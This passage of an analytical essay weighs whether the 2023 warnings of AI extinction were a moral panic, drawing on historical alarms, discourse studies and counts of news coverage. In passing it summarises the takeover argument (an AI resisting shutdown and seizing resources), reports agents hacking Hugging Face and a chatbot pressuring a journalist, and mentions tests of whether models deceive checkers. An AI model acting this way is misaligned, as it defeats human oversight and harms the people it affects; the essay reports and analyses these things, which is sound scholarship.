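That rule also counts against Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, as he says at the end of the essay. The Center for Data Innovation, which published Grady and Castro's paper, belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which takes money from large technology companies. Adam Thierer works for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Taylor Barkley for the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for light regulation of new technology. CSIS accepts donations from governments and from companies, including defence contractors. These ties don't make the examples false,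 but it would be inconsistent to dismiss the Center for AI Safety because of its donors and then take these organisations' lists on trust.

Their interest in avoiding regulation doesn't make false alarms harmless. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* blames excessive fear for the opposition to nuclear power, which led to more carbon emissions, and for the resistance to genetically modified crops. It also links Western fears of overpopulation to China's one-child policy and forced sterilisations. These are serious harms, and the people subjected to the population policies had no say in them. A government that treats every warning as true will eventually do serious harm without good reason.

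### Extinction panics

Harper also looks for precedents, but in fears of extinction rather than fears of technology in general. He thinks the closest match to the 2020s is the 1920s, when people had also just lived through a pandemic and watched machines change war and work.

Winston Churchill asked in his 1924 essay *Shall We All Commit Suicide?* whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a township. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1925 that only divine intervention could save humanity if anyone released the energy inside the atom. Others feared machines. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* ends with robots wiping out humanity. After it opened in Tokyo, the Japanese biologist Makoto Nishimura set out to build a kinder robot.

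Harper sees these as elite panics, which prominent people spread in times of upheaval, partly because they were afraid of losing their own position. He does not conclude that the fears were baseless, and it would be hard to defend that conclusion, since Churchill and Haldane had described nuclear weapons twenty years before anyone built one. They were wrong if they thought extinction was close, but they saw that physics might soon let people destroy cities with a single bomb, which almost nobody else had noticed.

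Harper considers such a fear a panic when it is fatalistic, resting on the conviction that people are too greedy or too violent to save themselves. Unlike the sociologists' definition, this one requires no folk devil and no comparison between the fear and the size of the danger. By Harper's definition, the two open letters of 2023 were not very panicky, since people who ask for a pause or a "global priority" presumably think it might help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes closer to panic in this sense. As Weiss-Blatt and colleagues recount, he wrote in 2022 that survival was unattainable and that his institute would help humanity die with more dignity. But in 2023 he called on governments to shut down the largest AI training runs, so even he had not entirely given up.

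Harper's policy conclusion is nearly the opposite of Andreessen's. In 1925, less than a year after Churchill's essay, governments signed the Geneva Protocol against the use of chemical and biological weapons, and armies did not use gas on European battlefields in the Second World War. Harper takes this as proof that frightened people can do something useful. The protocol did not stop Italy from using mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, however, and fear of retaliation probably did as much as the treaty to keep gas off European battlefields.

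He also takes comfort from the fact that nearly every generation has expected to be the last, and all of them have been wrong. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody would be left to look back on a correct prediction of human extinction. A historian who counts such predictions will find that none came true, whether the risk in each case was one in a million or one in ten. The count can still refute people who said that extinction was certain by a particular date, and it shows that people often misjudge such risks, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who sounds sure.

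### How the list decides the answer

Every event belongs to many groups, and the groups can have very different track records. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The alarm about AI is an alarm about a new medium, like the one about novels. It is also a warning from scientists about a product of their own field, a fear about faulty software and a prediction of the end of the world. The group a writer chooses for comparison largely determines whether the alarm seems warranted.

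The lists from Grady and Castro, Andreessen and Lewis share another fault, which is that they were compiled by people looking for false alarms. People also forget that correct alarms, such as the one over asbestos, were ever alarms.

With asbestos, the mistake was to react too little and too late. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. Companies went on selling it for most of the next century, and Britain did not ban the last kinds until 1999. Asbestos still kills more than 100,000 people a year around the world.

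In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had observed the damage, and manufacturers called the theory speculative, but in 1978 the United States banned most spray cans that used the gases. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to phase the gases out. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. Anyone who thinks governments should deal only with actual harms, as Weiss-Blatt and colleagues recommend, has to explain why it would have been better to wait until 1985 to act.

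The year 2000 computer bug is harder to classify. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Sceptics point out that countries which started late and spent much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. Defenders reply that those countries benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. The bug could do damage where people missed it. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. This harm was serious, but much smaller than the collapse of power grids and banks that some people had predicted.

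The table counts how many alarms came true on lists made from these six cases.

| Alarms on the list | Number | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, recorded music, films | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| The same three, plus asbestos and ozone | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| All six, counting the year 2000 bug as a false alarm | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| All six, counting it as a danger people averted | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Asbestos, ozone and the year 2000 bug as an averted danger | 3 | 3 | 100% |

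The supposed base rate rises from zero in the first row to 100% in the last, although no fact about AI changes between them. Six cases are far too few to estimate a base rate, but even sixty would give an unreliable estimate if someone had chosen them to make a point.

Longer lists with the opposite slant exist. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment for a report that the European Environment Agency published in 2013. They found only four in which regulators had clearly acted against a danger that wasn't there, including the American swine flu campaign of 1976. Their strict test excluded alarms that never led to regulation and cases where scientists were still arguing, so the panic about novels would not count as a false alarm.

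A fair list would need a selection rule chosen before anyone looked at how the cases turned out. For example, a researcher could take every technological danger that reached the front page of a particular newspaper between 1950 and 2000, then have other people judge each outcome. None of the critics in 2023 did anything like this. I would guess that most of the alarms were exaggerated, as the critics say, because newspapers print many frightening stories. But if even one in ten was sound, that would be plenty of reason to look into each new one.

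### Warnings from the builders

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues concede that the reaction against AI is unprecedented. They point out that when critics attacked Facebook, its founder Mark Zuckerberg did not announce that his product might wipe out humanity. Several people building AI did say this about theirs. Grady and Castro attribute tech panics to snobbish elites, threatened industries, professional critics and the news media, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not fit easily into any of these groups.

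Andreessen argues that AI's inventors are boasting when they warn about it, and that people should watch what they do rather than what they say. He compares them to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who agonised about having built the atomic bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann remarked that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. This may well describe some of AI's inventors, but it is an odd comparison to use in arguing that the danger is imaginary, because the danger of the atomic bomb was real.

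People who build a technology have warned of its dangers before, and their record is mixed. Thomas Edison took part in the panic about electricity that Andreessen cites. In 1889 he published an article on the dangers of electric lighting and campaigned against high-voltage alternating current, which his competitor George Westinghouse was selling. He had an obvious commercial motive, but the wires were also killing people. Engineers later made alternating current safe enough that it now supplies nearly every home.

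In June 1945 a group of scientists working on the atomic bomb told the American government in the Franck Report that using it without warning would lead to an arms race. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. A later alarm, about nanotechnology, has not come true. The engineer Eric Drexler, who did much to popularise the field, described in 1986 how tiny self-copying machines might consume the living world, but he later played the danger down.

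The closest parallel is probably the alarm over gene splicing. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to take genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters and put them into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists, several of whom had helped to invent the technique, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, and researchers largely did.

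About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most research on recombinant DNA could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and that nobody should yet do the most dangerous ones. The American government issued rules along these lines in 1976. It relaxed them within a few years because the experiments had proved much safer than people had feared. No epidemic followed, and by 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

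People still disagree about whether Asilomar was a false alarm. James Watson signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it. Others think the scientists acted as they should have, given that they did not yet know the risk. The specific fear was mostly mistaken, but the pause was short and did little harm compared with what an escaped tumour virus might have done.

The Future of Life Institute clearly had this history in mind, since it held a conference on AI at Asilomar in 2017. Its pause letter was much less successful than Berg's. Berg and his co-signers asked for a halt to work they did themselves, in a small field funded mostly by public grants. Most signers of the 2023 letter did not run the laboratories it was aimed at, and those laboratories were competing for a very large market. Elon Musk signed it and, as Grady and Castro point out, set up his own AI company within a month.

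Biologists could also check whether they were wrong by testing whether their weakened bacteria survived in the gut. When the bacteria did not survive, the rules could change. Andreessen's best question about the AI warnings is "What would falsify the hypothesis?" No single experiment could settle whether AI will cause human extinction, but researchers can test narrower claims, such as whether a model will deceive the people checking it or help a novice make a pathogen. Consistently reassuring results would be a reason to relax the precautions, as they were for gene splicing.

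## Discourse studies of the warnings and promises

Several social scientists and philosophers have studied what people wrote during the 2023 surge, from company websites and newspaper articles to manifestos and academic papers.

Discourse analysis can show how writers framed a danger, whose interests the framing suited and what they left out, but not whether the alarm was disproportionate. That depends on the size of the danger, which nobody can work out from the wording. "We could all die" would be a reasonable warning if a large asteroid were approaching. Discourse analysis also cannot show whether the audience believed a text, since people can read a frightening headline and ignore it.

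The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that anyone who makes a serious statement implicitly claims that it is true, that they mean it, and that it is right to say it. *Talking existential risk into being* applies these three claims to the argument that uncontrolled AI could lead to human extinction. The distinction is useful because critics of the 2023 warnings often draw conclusions about the danger from doubts about the speakers' sincerity.

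### Four building blocks of chatbot hype

Bareis studied archived versions of six chatbot websites and articles from the New York Times, all from November 2022 to August 2024. He added blog posts, tweets and other statements by 17 prominent figures, from Altman and Musk to Hinton and Bengio. His newspaper searches produced 866 hits, from which he picked 86 articles by hand. He then looked for recurring metaphors, stories and theatrical effects, and found four building blocks of the hype:

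- Strategic ignorance: companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, although the underlying models worked by predicting text. ChatGPT's page invited users to "Ask me anything".
- The weird and eerie: users and journalists took fright at uncanny behaviour, such as the Microsoft chatbot's attempt to persuade Roose to leave his wife.
- The battle: the press described a thrilling race among technology giants.
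- Crossing the line of the normal: prominent people spoke of AI as an apocalypse or an almost religious calling. Bareis puts both open letters here, and thinks the frenzy peaked with the first.

These blocks had different authors. Companies wrote the websites, journalists and users publicised the strange conversations, and non-profits published the letters. Bareis found that the New York Times used the battle metaphor more than the executives did. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the newspaper that talk of a "race" sometimes concerned him. The companies also differed from one another, and three of the six chatbots, those from Google, IBM and the French company Mistral, had fairly sober opening pages. These differences make a coordinated campaign unlikely, though people can feed the same excitement without planning it together.

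Because Bareis chose articles by hand from one newspaper, his study shows that these themes existed but not how common they were. He also calls the public a "complicit" audience without studying any readers.

A bigger problem is Bareis's definition of hype, which includes only promises that are "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible". Anyone who calls the open letters hype in this sense has already decided that they were wrong. Bareis's main grounds are that language models do not understand what they write and are not designed for facts or logic. The second point is less convincing now, and neither would have settled in 2023 whether the letters were wrong, since they were mostly about systems that did not yet exist.

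Bareis borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of "bullshit", which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. He therefore advises critics to deny hypers a platform or, failing that, to question their right to speak with authority, rather than argue with them about plausibility. This might work well against an empty sales pitch, but it would work equally well against a correct warning. A spray-can manufacturer could have used it against Molina and Rowland, who correctly warned that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

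### Hidden assumptions in the academic literature

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined academic work on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, and found 233 entries. After they removed duplicates and papers that were not mainly about the subject, 81 remained. At least two of the three researchers read each one, noting how it defined AI, how it dealt with time and probability, and what it assumed about the conditions in which AI develops.

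Many of the papers treated AI as a rival to humans and measured its progress by contests such as chess. Many also linked the loss of control to consciousness or sentience, and one predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality". Calculations of probabilities and dates were very common. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, electricity, money and political support that advanced AI would need. In one exception, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that physical limits and falling research productivity would slow any runaway growth in machine intelligence.

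The missing chips and power stations matter a great deal in a paper that predicts when dangerous AI will arrive, but much less in one about what would happen if it did.

The criticism about consciousness applies only to some versions of the argument. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) quotes a passage in which the Future of Life Institute attributed the danger to AI's competence, and explicitly not to malevolence or consciousness. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument in steps, none of which requires a machine to feel anything. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so an AI may pursue a slightly different goal. Almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both make success more likely. If it can also improve itself until it is far more capable than people, they may be unable to stop it.

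Bareis and colleagues also argue that numbers make speculation seem objective and make authors look like experts on the future. This can happen, and a probability with no reasoning behind it may impress readers more than it should. But if a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of some event by 2030, people can later check that forecast along with the forecaster's other predictions, which they can't do with a bare claim that AI "could spiral out of control".

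They conclude that the futures in these papers are closer to what Brock calls "wishful worries" than to plausible paths that policymakers should prioritise. Their evidence doesn't support such a strong verdict. Even if many of the arguments in the 81 papers are bad, the conclusion they argue for could still be true. The sample also leaves out the blogs, books and commentaries where, they acknowledge, most of the debate takes place. And they report their findings as "many" or "almost no" rather than as counts, so readers cannot tell how typical the worst examples are.

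Their practical contribution is a list of questions to ask about any text on existential risk, including whether the author slides from present-day AI to a superintelligence, whether the argument takes account of economic and material conditions, and whether the author has a financial or political interest in the subject. The same questions apply equally well to promises that AI will cure every disease.

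### Promises about general intelligence

Belsunces Gonçalves studied those promises as well as the warnings to explain how excitement about artificial general intelligence lasts so long. He read statements and documents by leading promoters of the idea, though he doesn't list them or explain how he chose them. He found nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern what the technology is, what it will do, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

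His best examples show how vagueness can help a company. Hassabis has said that general intelligence could cure terrible diseases, find new sources of energy and eventually let people colonise the galaxy. Investors who agree on little else can all find something to like in that. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly had a much more concrete definition, under which general intelligence would be achieved once the technology had generated at least $100 billion in profits.

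Belsunces Gonçalves also suggests that predicted dates often shift with funding cycles and competition. He could easily test this by comparing the dates of predictions with those of funding rounds, but he doesn't. Some predictions are more definite than his theory implies. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2028 at 50 per cent. The date is clear, although people might still argue about whether a particular system counts.

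The study also misdates the pause letter, placing it six days after Altman testified to the United States Senate about AI on 16 May 2023. The letter came out about eight weeks before the hearing. The error matters because it makes a company head seem to have raised the alarm before outside campaigners, when the campaigners came first.

Belsunces Gonçalves calls Hinton, Bostrom and Yudkowsky "cyberlibertarians", a term he also uses for investors such as Andreessen who oppose regulation. Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that these people belong in one group. They compared one text from each of three camps: a 2025 statement by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Andreessen's "techno-optimist" manifesto of 2023, and the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru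 founded to study AI's effects on marginalised communities. They asked what future each text described, whose values it favoured, what role it gave technology and how much control it attributed to people.

Yudkowsky's institute warned that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and called on governments to halt or strictly control its development. It accused the AI laboratories of failing to take the problem seriously. Andreessen wrote that more technology could solve any material problem, and treated regulation as an enemy of progress. Gebru's institute wanted communities to help design technology and to be able to refuse harmful systems. One text cannot represent a whole camp, but the two institutes are much closer to each other than to Andreessen on whether society may stop companies from building something.

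### The inverted panic

Luccioni and LaCroix combine hype and moral panic in a single theory. They start with the term "AI", which can refer to a chatbot, a small program that helps detect breast cancer, a research field or a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Because the term sounds like the name of one thing, people picture a single machine with a will of its own and then forget about the companies and workers who build the real systems.

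Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the panic about AI inverts Cohen's account of moral panics. In Cohen's account, editors, politicians and other respectable people condemn a group with little power, the "folk devil". In the panic about AI, according to Luccioni and LaCroix, the main alarmists are the chief executives, chief scientists and major investors of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They describe the folk devil as a "fictional, hyper-capable, anthropomorphic projection" of these companies' own product.

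They think alarm benefits the industry in several ways. It advertises the product and helps companies ask for money, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules, on the grounds that America must build the machine before China does. Licences and safety rules may be harder on small competitors than on the largest laboratories. While people argue about a future superintelligence, they pay less attention to the electricity and water that data centres use, the treatment of workers, copyright and surveillance. Companies can even use the idea of a machine with a will of its own as an excuse. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They say that blaming the agents' behaviour made a corporate security failure look like an unpredictable quirk.

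In this theory, the industry's opponents accidentally strengthen it. A protester who carries a picture of the Terminator helps persuade people that such a machine is coming. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* makes a similar complaint about the pause letter and the newspapers that repeated its claims. Luccioni and LaCroix want critics to name the specific systems they object to, and governments to apply existing laws on negligence, consumer protection and competition. They suggest modelling new laws on the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which governments signed while the science was still developing and amended as scientists learned more.

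The paper's point about language is a good one, because a school worried about essays and a town worried about a data centre have different problems, and a law about "AI" may solve neither. But its claims about who is spreading the panic need evidence, and it does not collect a set of texts to test them. Of the six headlines it lists as examples of catastrophic coverage, two name Altman or Anthropic, one credits "researchers", and three name nobody.

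Some of their own examples also count against the idea that the warnings divert attention from present harms: polls in which most Americans oppose new data centres, temporary bans on building them in places from San Francisco to Thailand, and protests in several countries. The public has clearly noticed data centres, though opposition to them might have been even greater without the talk of extinction.

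Luccioni and LaCroix also do not show that the fear of extinction is disproportionate. The research they cite on exaggerated fears is about the worry that AI companions would leave users lonely. For catastrophic risk, they rely on the machine not existing yet. That is true of any danger people hope to prevent before it arrives, including some of the damage the Montreal agreement was meant to prevent. Using an imaginary machine as the folk devil also stretches Cohen's term a long way, because the Mods and Rockers were real teenagers whom courts could punish unfairly. If anything people fear can be a folk devil, every warning has one, and finding one does not help us tell a moral panic from a warranted concern.

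### Who wrote, organised and signed the warnings

The premise that company leaders were the main source of the warnings is mostly wrong for 2023. The Future of Life Institute drafted the pause letter, approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry before publishing it, and collected the signatures. The Center for AI Safety did the same for the extinction statement. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter, which asked their companies to stop work.

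Struckman and Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people and received 37 contributions, including interviews with 21 signatories. Hardly any had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory admitted to not having read all of it.

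Most of them wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious, since no company wanted to slow down alone. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs, environmental damage and the concentration of power in a few companies, which are largely the problems that Luccioni and LaCroix say the warnings obscure. The sample was small, and the people who replied may not have been typical. Little can be inferred from the results about the extinction statement, because it was a single sentence that signatories could hardly have overlooked.

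The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were only three of the more than 350 early signatories of that statement. A reader who distrusts them can ignore their signatures and lose almost no evidence, because under the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, the list counts as about 4.9 independent experts with or without them. Some of the other signatories also worked for AI companies, and a cautious reader might ignore them too, but that would still leave a long list of academics.

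The premise is stronger if it includes money. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute a lot of money before he started his own AI company. Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for AI Safety, invested in the same round. Some of the people who paid for the warnings therefore stood to profit from AI. But they would also have lost money if governments had stopped its development, so it is hard to tell whether funding the warnings served their financial interests.

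Company leaders also spread the alarm in their own words. In February 2023 Altman wrote that the transition to superintelligence was perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history. A statement like this from the head of a famous company reaches people who would never read a letter from a non-profit. The leaders made the warnings more prominent and more believable, although they did not start them.

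### From the speakers' interests to exaggeration

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophe so that discrimination, deepfakes and other present problems seem small. Such talk may also lead politicians to conclude that only the companies can control what they have built. He contrasts this with how other industries responded to concerns about harm. In December 1953, American cigarette manufacturers met to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful and decided to say that more research was needed. Other industries copied them, and nuclear companies always played down the risk of an accident.

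Kayser-Bril points out that neither an American government document from 2016 nor a European Commission one from 2021 listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement in a speech, and a few seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. This is good evidence that the warning had reached the top of European politics, but weaker evidence of an industry strategy, partly because Kayser-Bril attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic instead of the Center for AI Safety.

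The argument from the speakers' interests has four steps:

1. Warnings of extinction benefit the people who make them.
2. Those people make the warnings because of the benefit.
3. They therefore describe the danger as greater than the evidence suggests.
4. So the real danger is smaller than they say.

The first step is plausible for some speakers, but a warning can also harm the speaker's interests. The Center for AI Safety helped to draft a Californian bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophes. According to Bareis, big technology companies lobbied against it, and the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in September 2024. Perhaps the companies wanted people to talk about the risks but didn't want a law. If so, the campaigners who helped to write the bill wanted something quite different from the industry, and it would be a mistake to treat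 them as its salespeople.

The second step needs evidence about motives, such as internal emails or a pattern of warnings timed to help fundraising. The third needs an independent estimate of the danger. A critic who has one could publish it, and the speakers' motives would matter much less.

A bad motive can make a warning worthless as evidence without making the danger any smaller. Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, then learns that executives would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real. The warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the reader's estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

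The warning should lower that figure only if executives are less likely to issue it when the danger is real. Kayser-Bril's comparison gives a reason to think they are, since companies with a dangerous product usually deny the danger. If executives were half as likely to warn about a real danger as about an imaginary one, the reader's estimate should fall from 10 per cent to about 5.

A company can talk freely about a remote danger while hiding a specific one that might get it into legal trouble. In 2024 whistleblowers told the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to discourage staff from reporting safety risks, according to an account that Swoboda and colleagues cite. If that is right, the executives' public warnings are poor evidence for or against the danger. Researchers studied smokers to establish that cigarettes cause cancer, and the manufacturers'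 motives mattered mainly as a reason to doubt their denials.

### The distraction argument

Critics can also object that the warnings, even if true, draw attention away from AI's present harms. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes this view to Whittaker and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, who see talk of superintelligence as a distraction from the growing economic power of technology companies.

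Swoboda and colleagues rewrote the objection as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to propose laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it had occurred, whether talk of existential risk had caused it and whether it would be a distraction.

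They accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but point out that tobacco and energy executives were too, and that those executives usually played risks down. They found little evidence that companies talk mainly about the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, Pichai called the results unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. Politicians also acted on current problems. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other issues around the time he vetoed SB 1047, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

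On the second premise, they argue that attention is not always fixed. They cite work from 2023 that found steady or growing Google search interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations in that field. They accept that some choices involve a trade-off, since removing biased material from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent a takeover. Overall, they judge the distraction argument largely unsupported.

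This is a fair criticism of people who assert the distraction without evidence, but it doesn't show that no distraction occurred. Newsom might have signed more bills, or stronger ones, if nobody had mentioned extinction. Interest in AI ethics might also have grown faster without the warnings, since ChatGPT made people curious about every aspect of AI. Experiments can test for distraction more directly by showing some people warnings of extinction and others different material.

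Swoboda and colleagues also discuss two objections about the danger itself. One is that AI can cause a catastrophe only through human failings such as carelessness or malice, so society should work on those and not worry much about a takeover by machines. They reply that if every mistake counts as a human failing, the claim is true but unhelpful. To find out which mistakes could be fatal, researchers would have to study the same takeover scenarios that, according to the objection, deserve little attention.

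The other objection is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. They could refuse to build it, keep it away from weapons or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later chances would help much, because a machine far better than people at planning and persuasion could probably get round such measures. They take the earlier chances more seriously. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who is sceptical about the danger, wrote in 2019 that the way to deal with a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues note that the pause letter applied much the same principle.

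## What news coverage contained

Critics of the 2023 surge often said the press was full of talk of doom. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites Time's June 2023 cover, "The End of Humanity", and describes the media then as "flooded with doomsday scenarios". Columbia Journalism Review lists alarming headlines about chatbots, including one reporting that a "Godfather of AI" thought AI could kill humans and others about a robot that could do your job and a chatbot that might write your book.

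Lists of alarming stories don't show how common such stories were. Researchers who counted articles found that newspapers wrote much more about the dangers of AI after ChatGPT's release. Most of this coverage concerned fraud, jobs, privacy and other harms far less severe than extinction.

### Volume and tone

For most of AI's history, newspaper coverage of it was mostly positive. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz had crowdworkers rate how optimistic 30 years of New York Times articles were about AI, and found two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones. Later researchers disagreed about the trend. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites one analysis in which the tone of four publications grew more critical, and another in which most coverage from 1956 to 2018 was positive. The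 Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that Canadian researchers also found technology news in Canada "techno-optimistic".

News coverage of AI increased sharply after ChatGPT launched. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, used Google to collect 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before the launch and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842. Google may favour recent pages, which would exaggerate the increase, but Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, found a similar increase in a different database. Ten European and American newspapers published 273 headlines about AI in the six months before the launch and 1,409 in the six months after.

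The jump also shows the risk of announcing that a hype cycle has peaked. Ryazanov and colleagues mention two researchers who had found that coverage declined after 2018 and suggested that it had peaked that year, at least in serious English-language newspapers.

Neither count measures attention very well. A front-page story and a short item near the back each count as one article, however many people read them. The totals also don't show how much of each newspaper was about AI.

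### AI as a source of danger

Ryazanov and colleagues analysed what the articles said using frame semantics, which treats a sentence as describing a type of situation with roles in it. The verb "warn", for example, evokes a warning, with a speaker and a topic. Software labelled these situations, or frames, in 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

Frames related to danger rose from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent of the total, and the share of warnings roughly tripled. The proportion of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Some of this last increase would have happened anyway, because the average article mentioned AI a third more often than before and so had more chances to include a danger frame.

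A sentence can contain a danger frame without presenting AI as the danger, as when it describes software that helps doctors spot patients at risk of a stroke. Two coders therefore read 400 sentences with danger frames, half from before the launch and half from after it, to judge whether AI was the source of the danger. One coder found that it was in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones. The other found 31 and 67.5 per cent. With 200 sentences in each half, sampling error is about 7 percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the change.

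The coders read only sentences that already had something to do with danger, so these results don't show that two thirds of AI news was alarming. Much of the increase within those sentences came from specific abuses such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Some came from very broad or unspecified threats, which rose from 13 to 28 per cent of the sentences for one coder and from 16 to 30.5 per cent for the other. Ryazanov and colleagues give no separate figure for extinction.

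The growth in unspecified threats is some evidence for the moral panic reading, since people who have examined a danger can usually describe it. But the sample consisted of single sentences that named AI, so a journalist who wrote "experts say AI is dangerous" and explained why in the next sentence would still have added to the unspecified total.

Sentences about leaders and people making statements also became more common. In Cohen's account of a moral panic, politicians and other prominent people take a stand, but specialists with new evidence would also speak to journalists. Some of the extra warnings were probably reports of the pause letter, which was itself a warning.

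### An index of anxiety

Sanguinetti and Palomo wanted to measure alarm, which is more specific than positive or negative sentiment. Sentiment software scores the emotional tone of words, so it is unreliable for a headline such as "Artificial intelligence to detect breast cancer in the poorest women", which is good news about a terrible disease. A headline can also be negative without being alarming, such as one about a disappointing chatbot.

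Sanguinetti and Palomo's "AI anxiety index" combines nine features of a headline. These include whether AI is the grammatical subject, whether it does something people normally do, and whether the headline asks a question, refers to the future or addresses the reader. Headlines that name few real people, places or organisations score higher. The researchers used a statistical method called principal component analysis to group the features into three scores, then added these and converted the total to a scale from 0 to 10.

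Only one of the nine features, a set of negative scenarios such as machines escaping human control, is directly about danger. "Will ChatGPT write your wedding speech?" would therefore score well on more features than "Oxford scientists fear extinction from AI", which would score well on few. The nine features are also not very consistent with one another, with a reliability score of 0.587, below the 0.7 that researchers often look for.

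The index rose by 10.59 per cent after ChatGPT's launch. It fell by 6.82 per cent in the five national newspapers and rose by 61.41 per cent in the five regional ones. Part of the regional rise comes from a change in each paper's share of the headlines. La Voz de Galicia, which had the calmest coverage of the ten, roughly doubled its output from 79 headlines before the launch, while the Manchester Evening News, which had the most anxious coverage, multiplied its output by 27. That change would have raised the regional average even if neither paper had changed its style.

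Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones both before and after the launch, although the gap narrowed. The anxiety index began to fall in both groups of newspapers in March 2023, the month the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. Given how the index works, it probably measures something other than fear of catastrophe, although it is possible that headlines became calmer as the warnings became more extreme.

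Both this study and the one by Ryazanov and colleagues end on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so they exclude nearly all coverage of that statement and all later coverage of AI risk.

### The share given to existential risk

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the best evidence on coverage of extinction itself. The researchers collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to pick out articles that described an effect of AI, list the negative effects in each and sort these into categories. Two of the researchers had already sorted 1,060 of the effects by hand, so they could check the model's sorting against their own.

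The model found negative effects in 16,312 articles. The table shows how many of these articles mentioned each type of risk and how often that type appeared among the effects people sorted by hand. An article can count towards several types.

| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting harm | Share of hand-sorted effects |
|---|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs, deception and elections | 50.6% | 28.2% |
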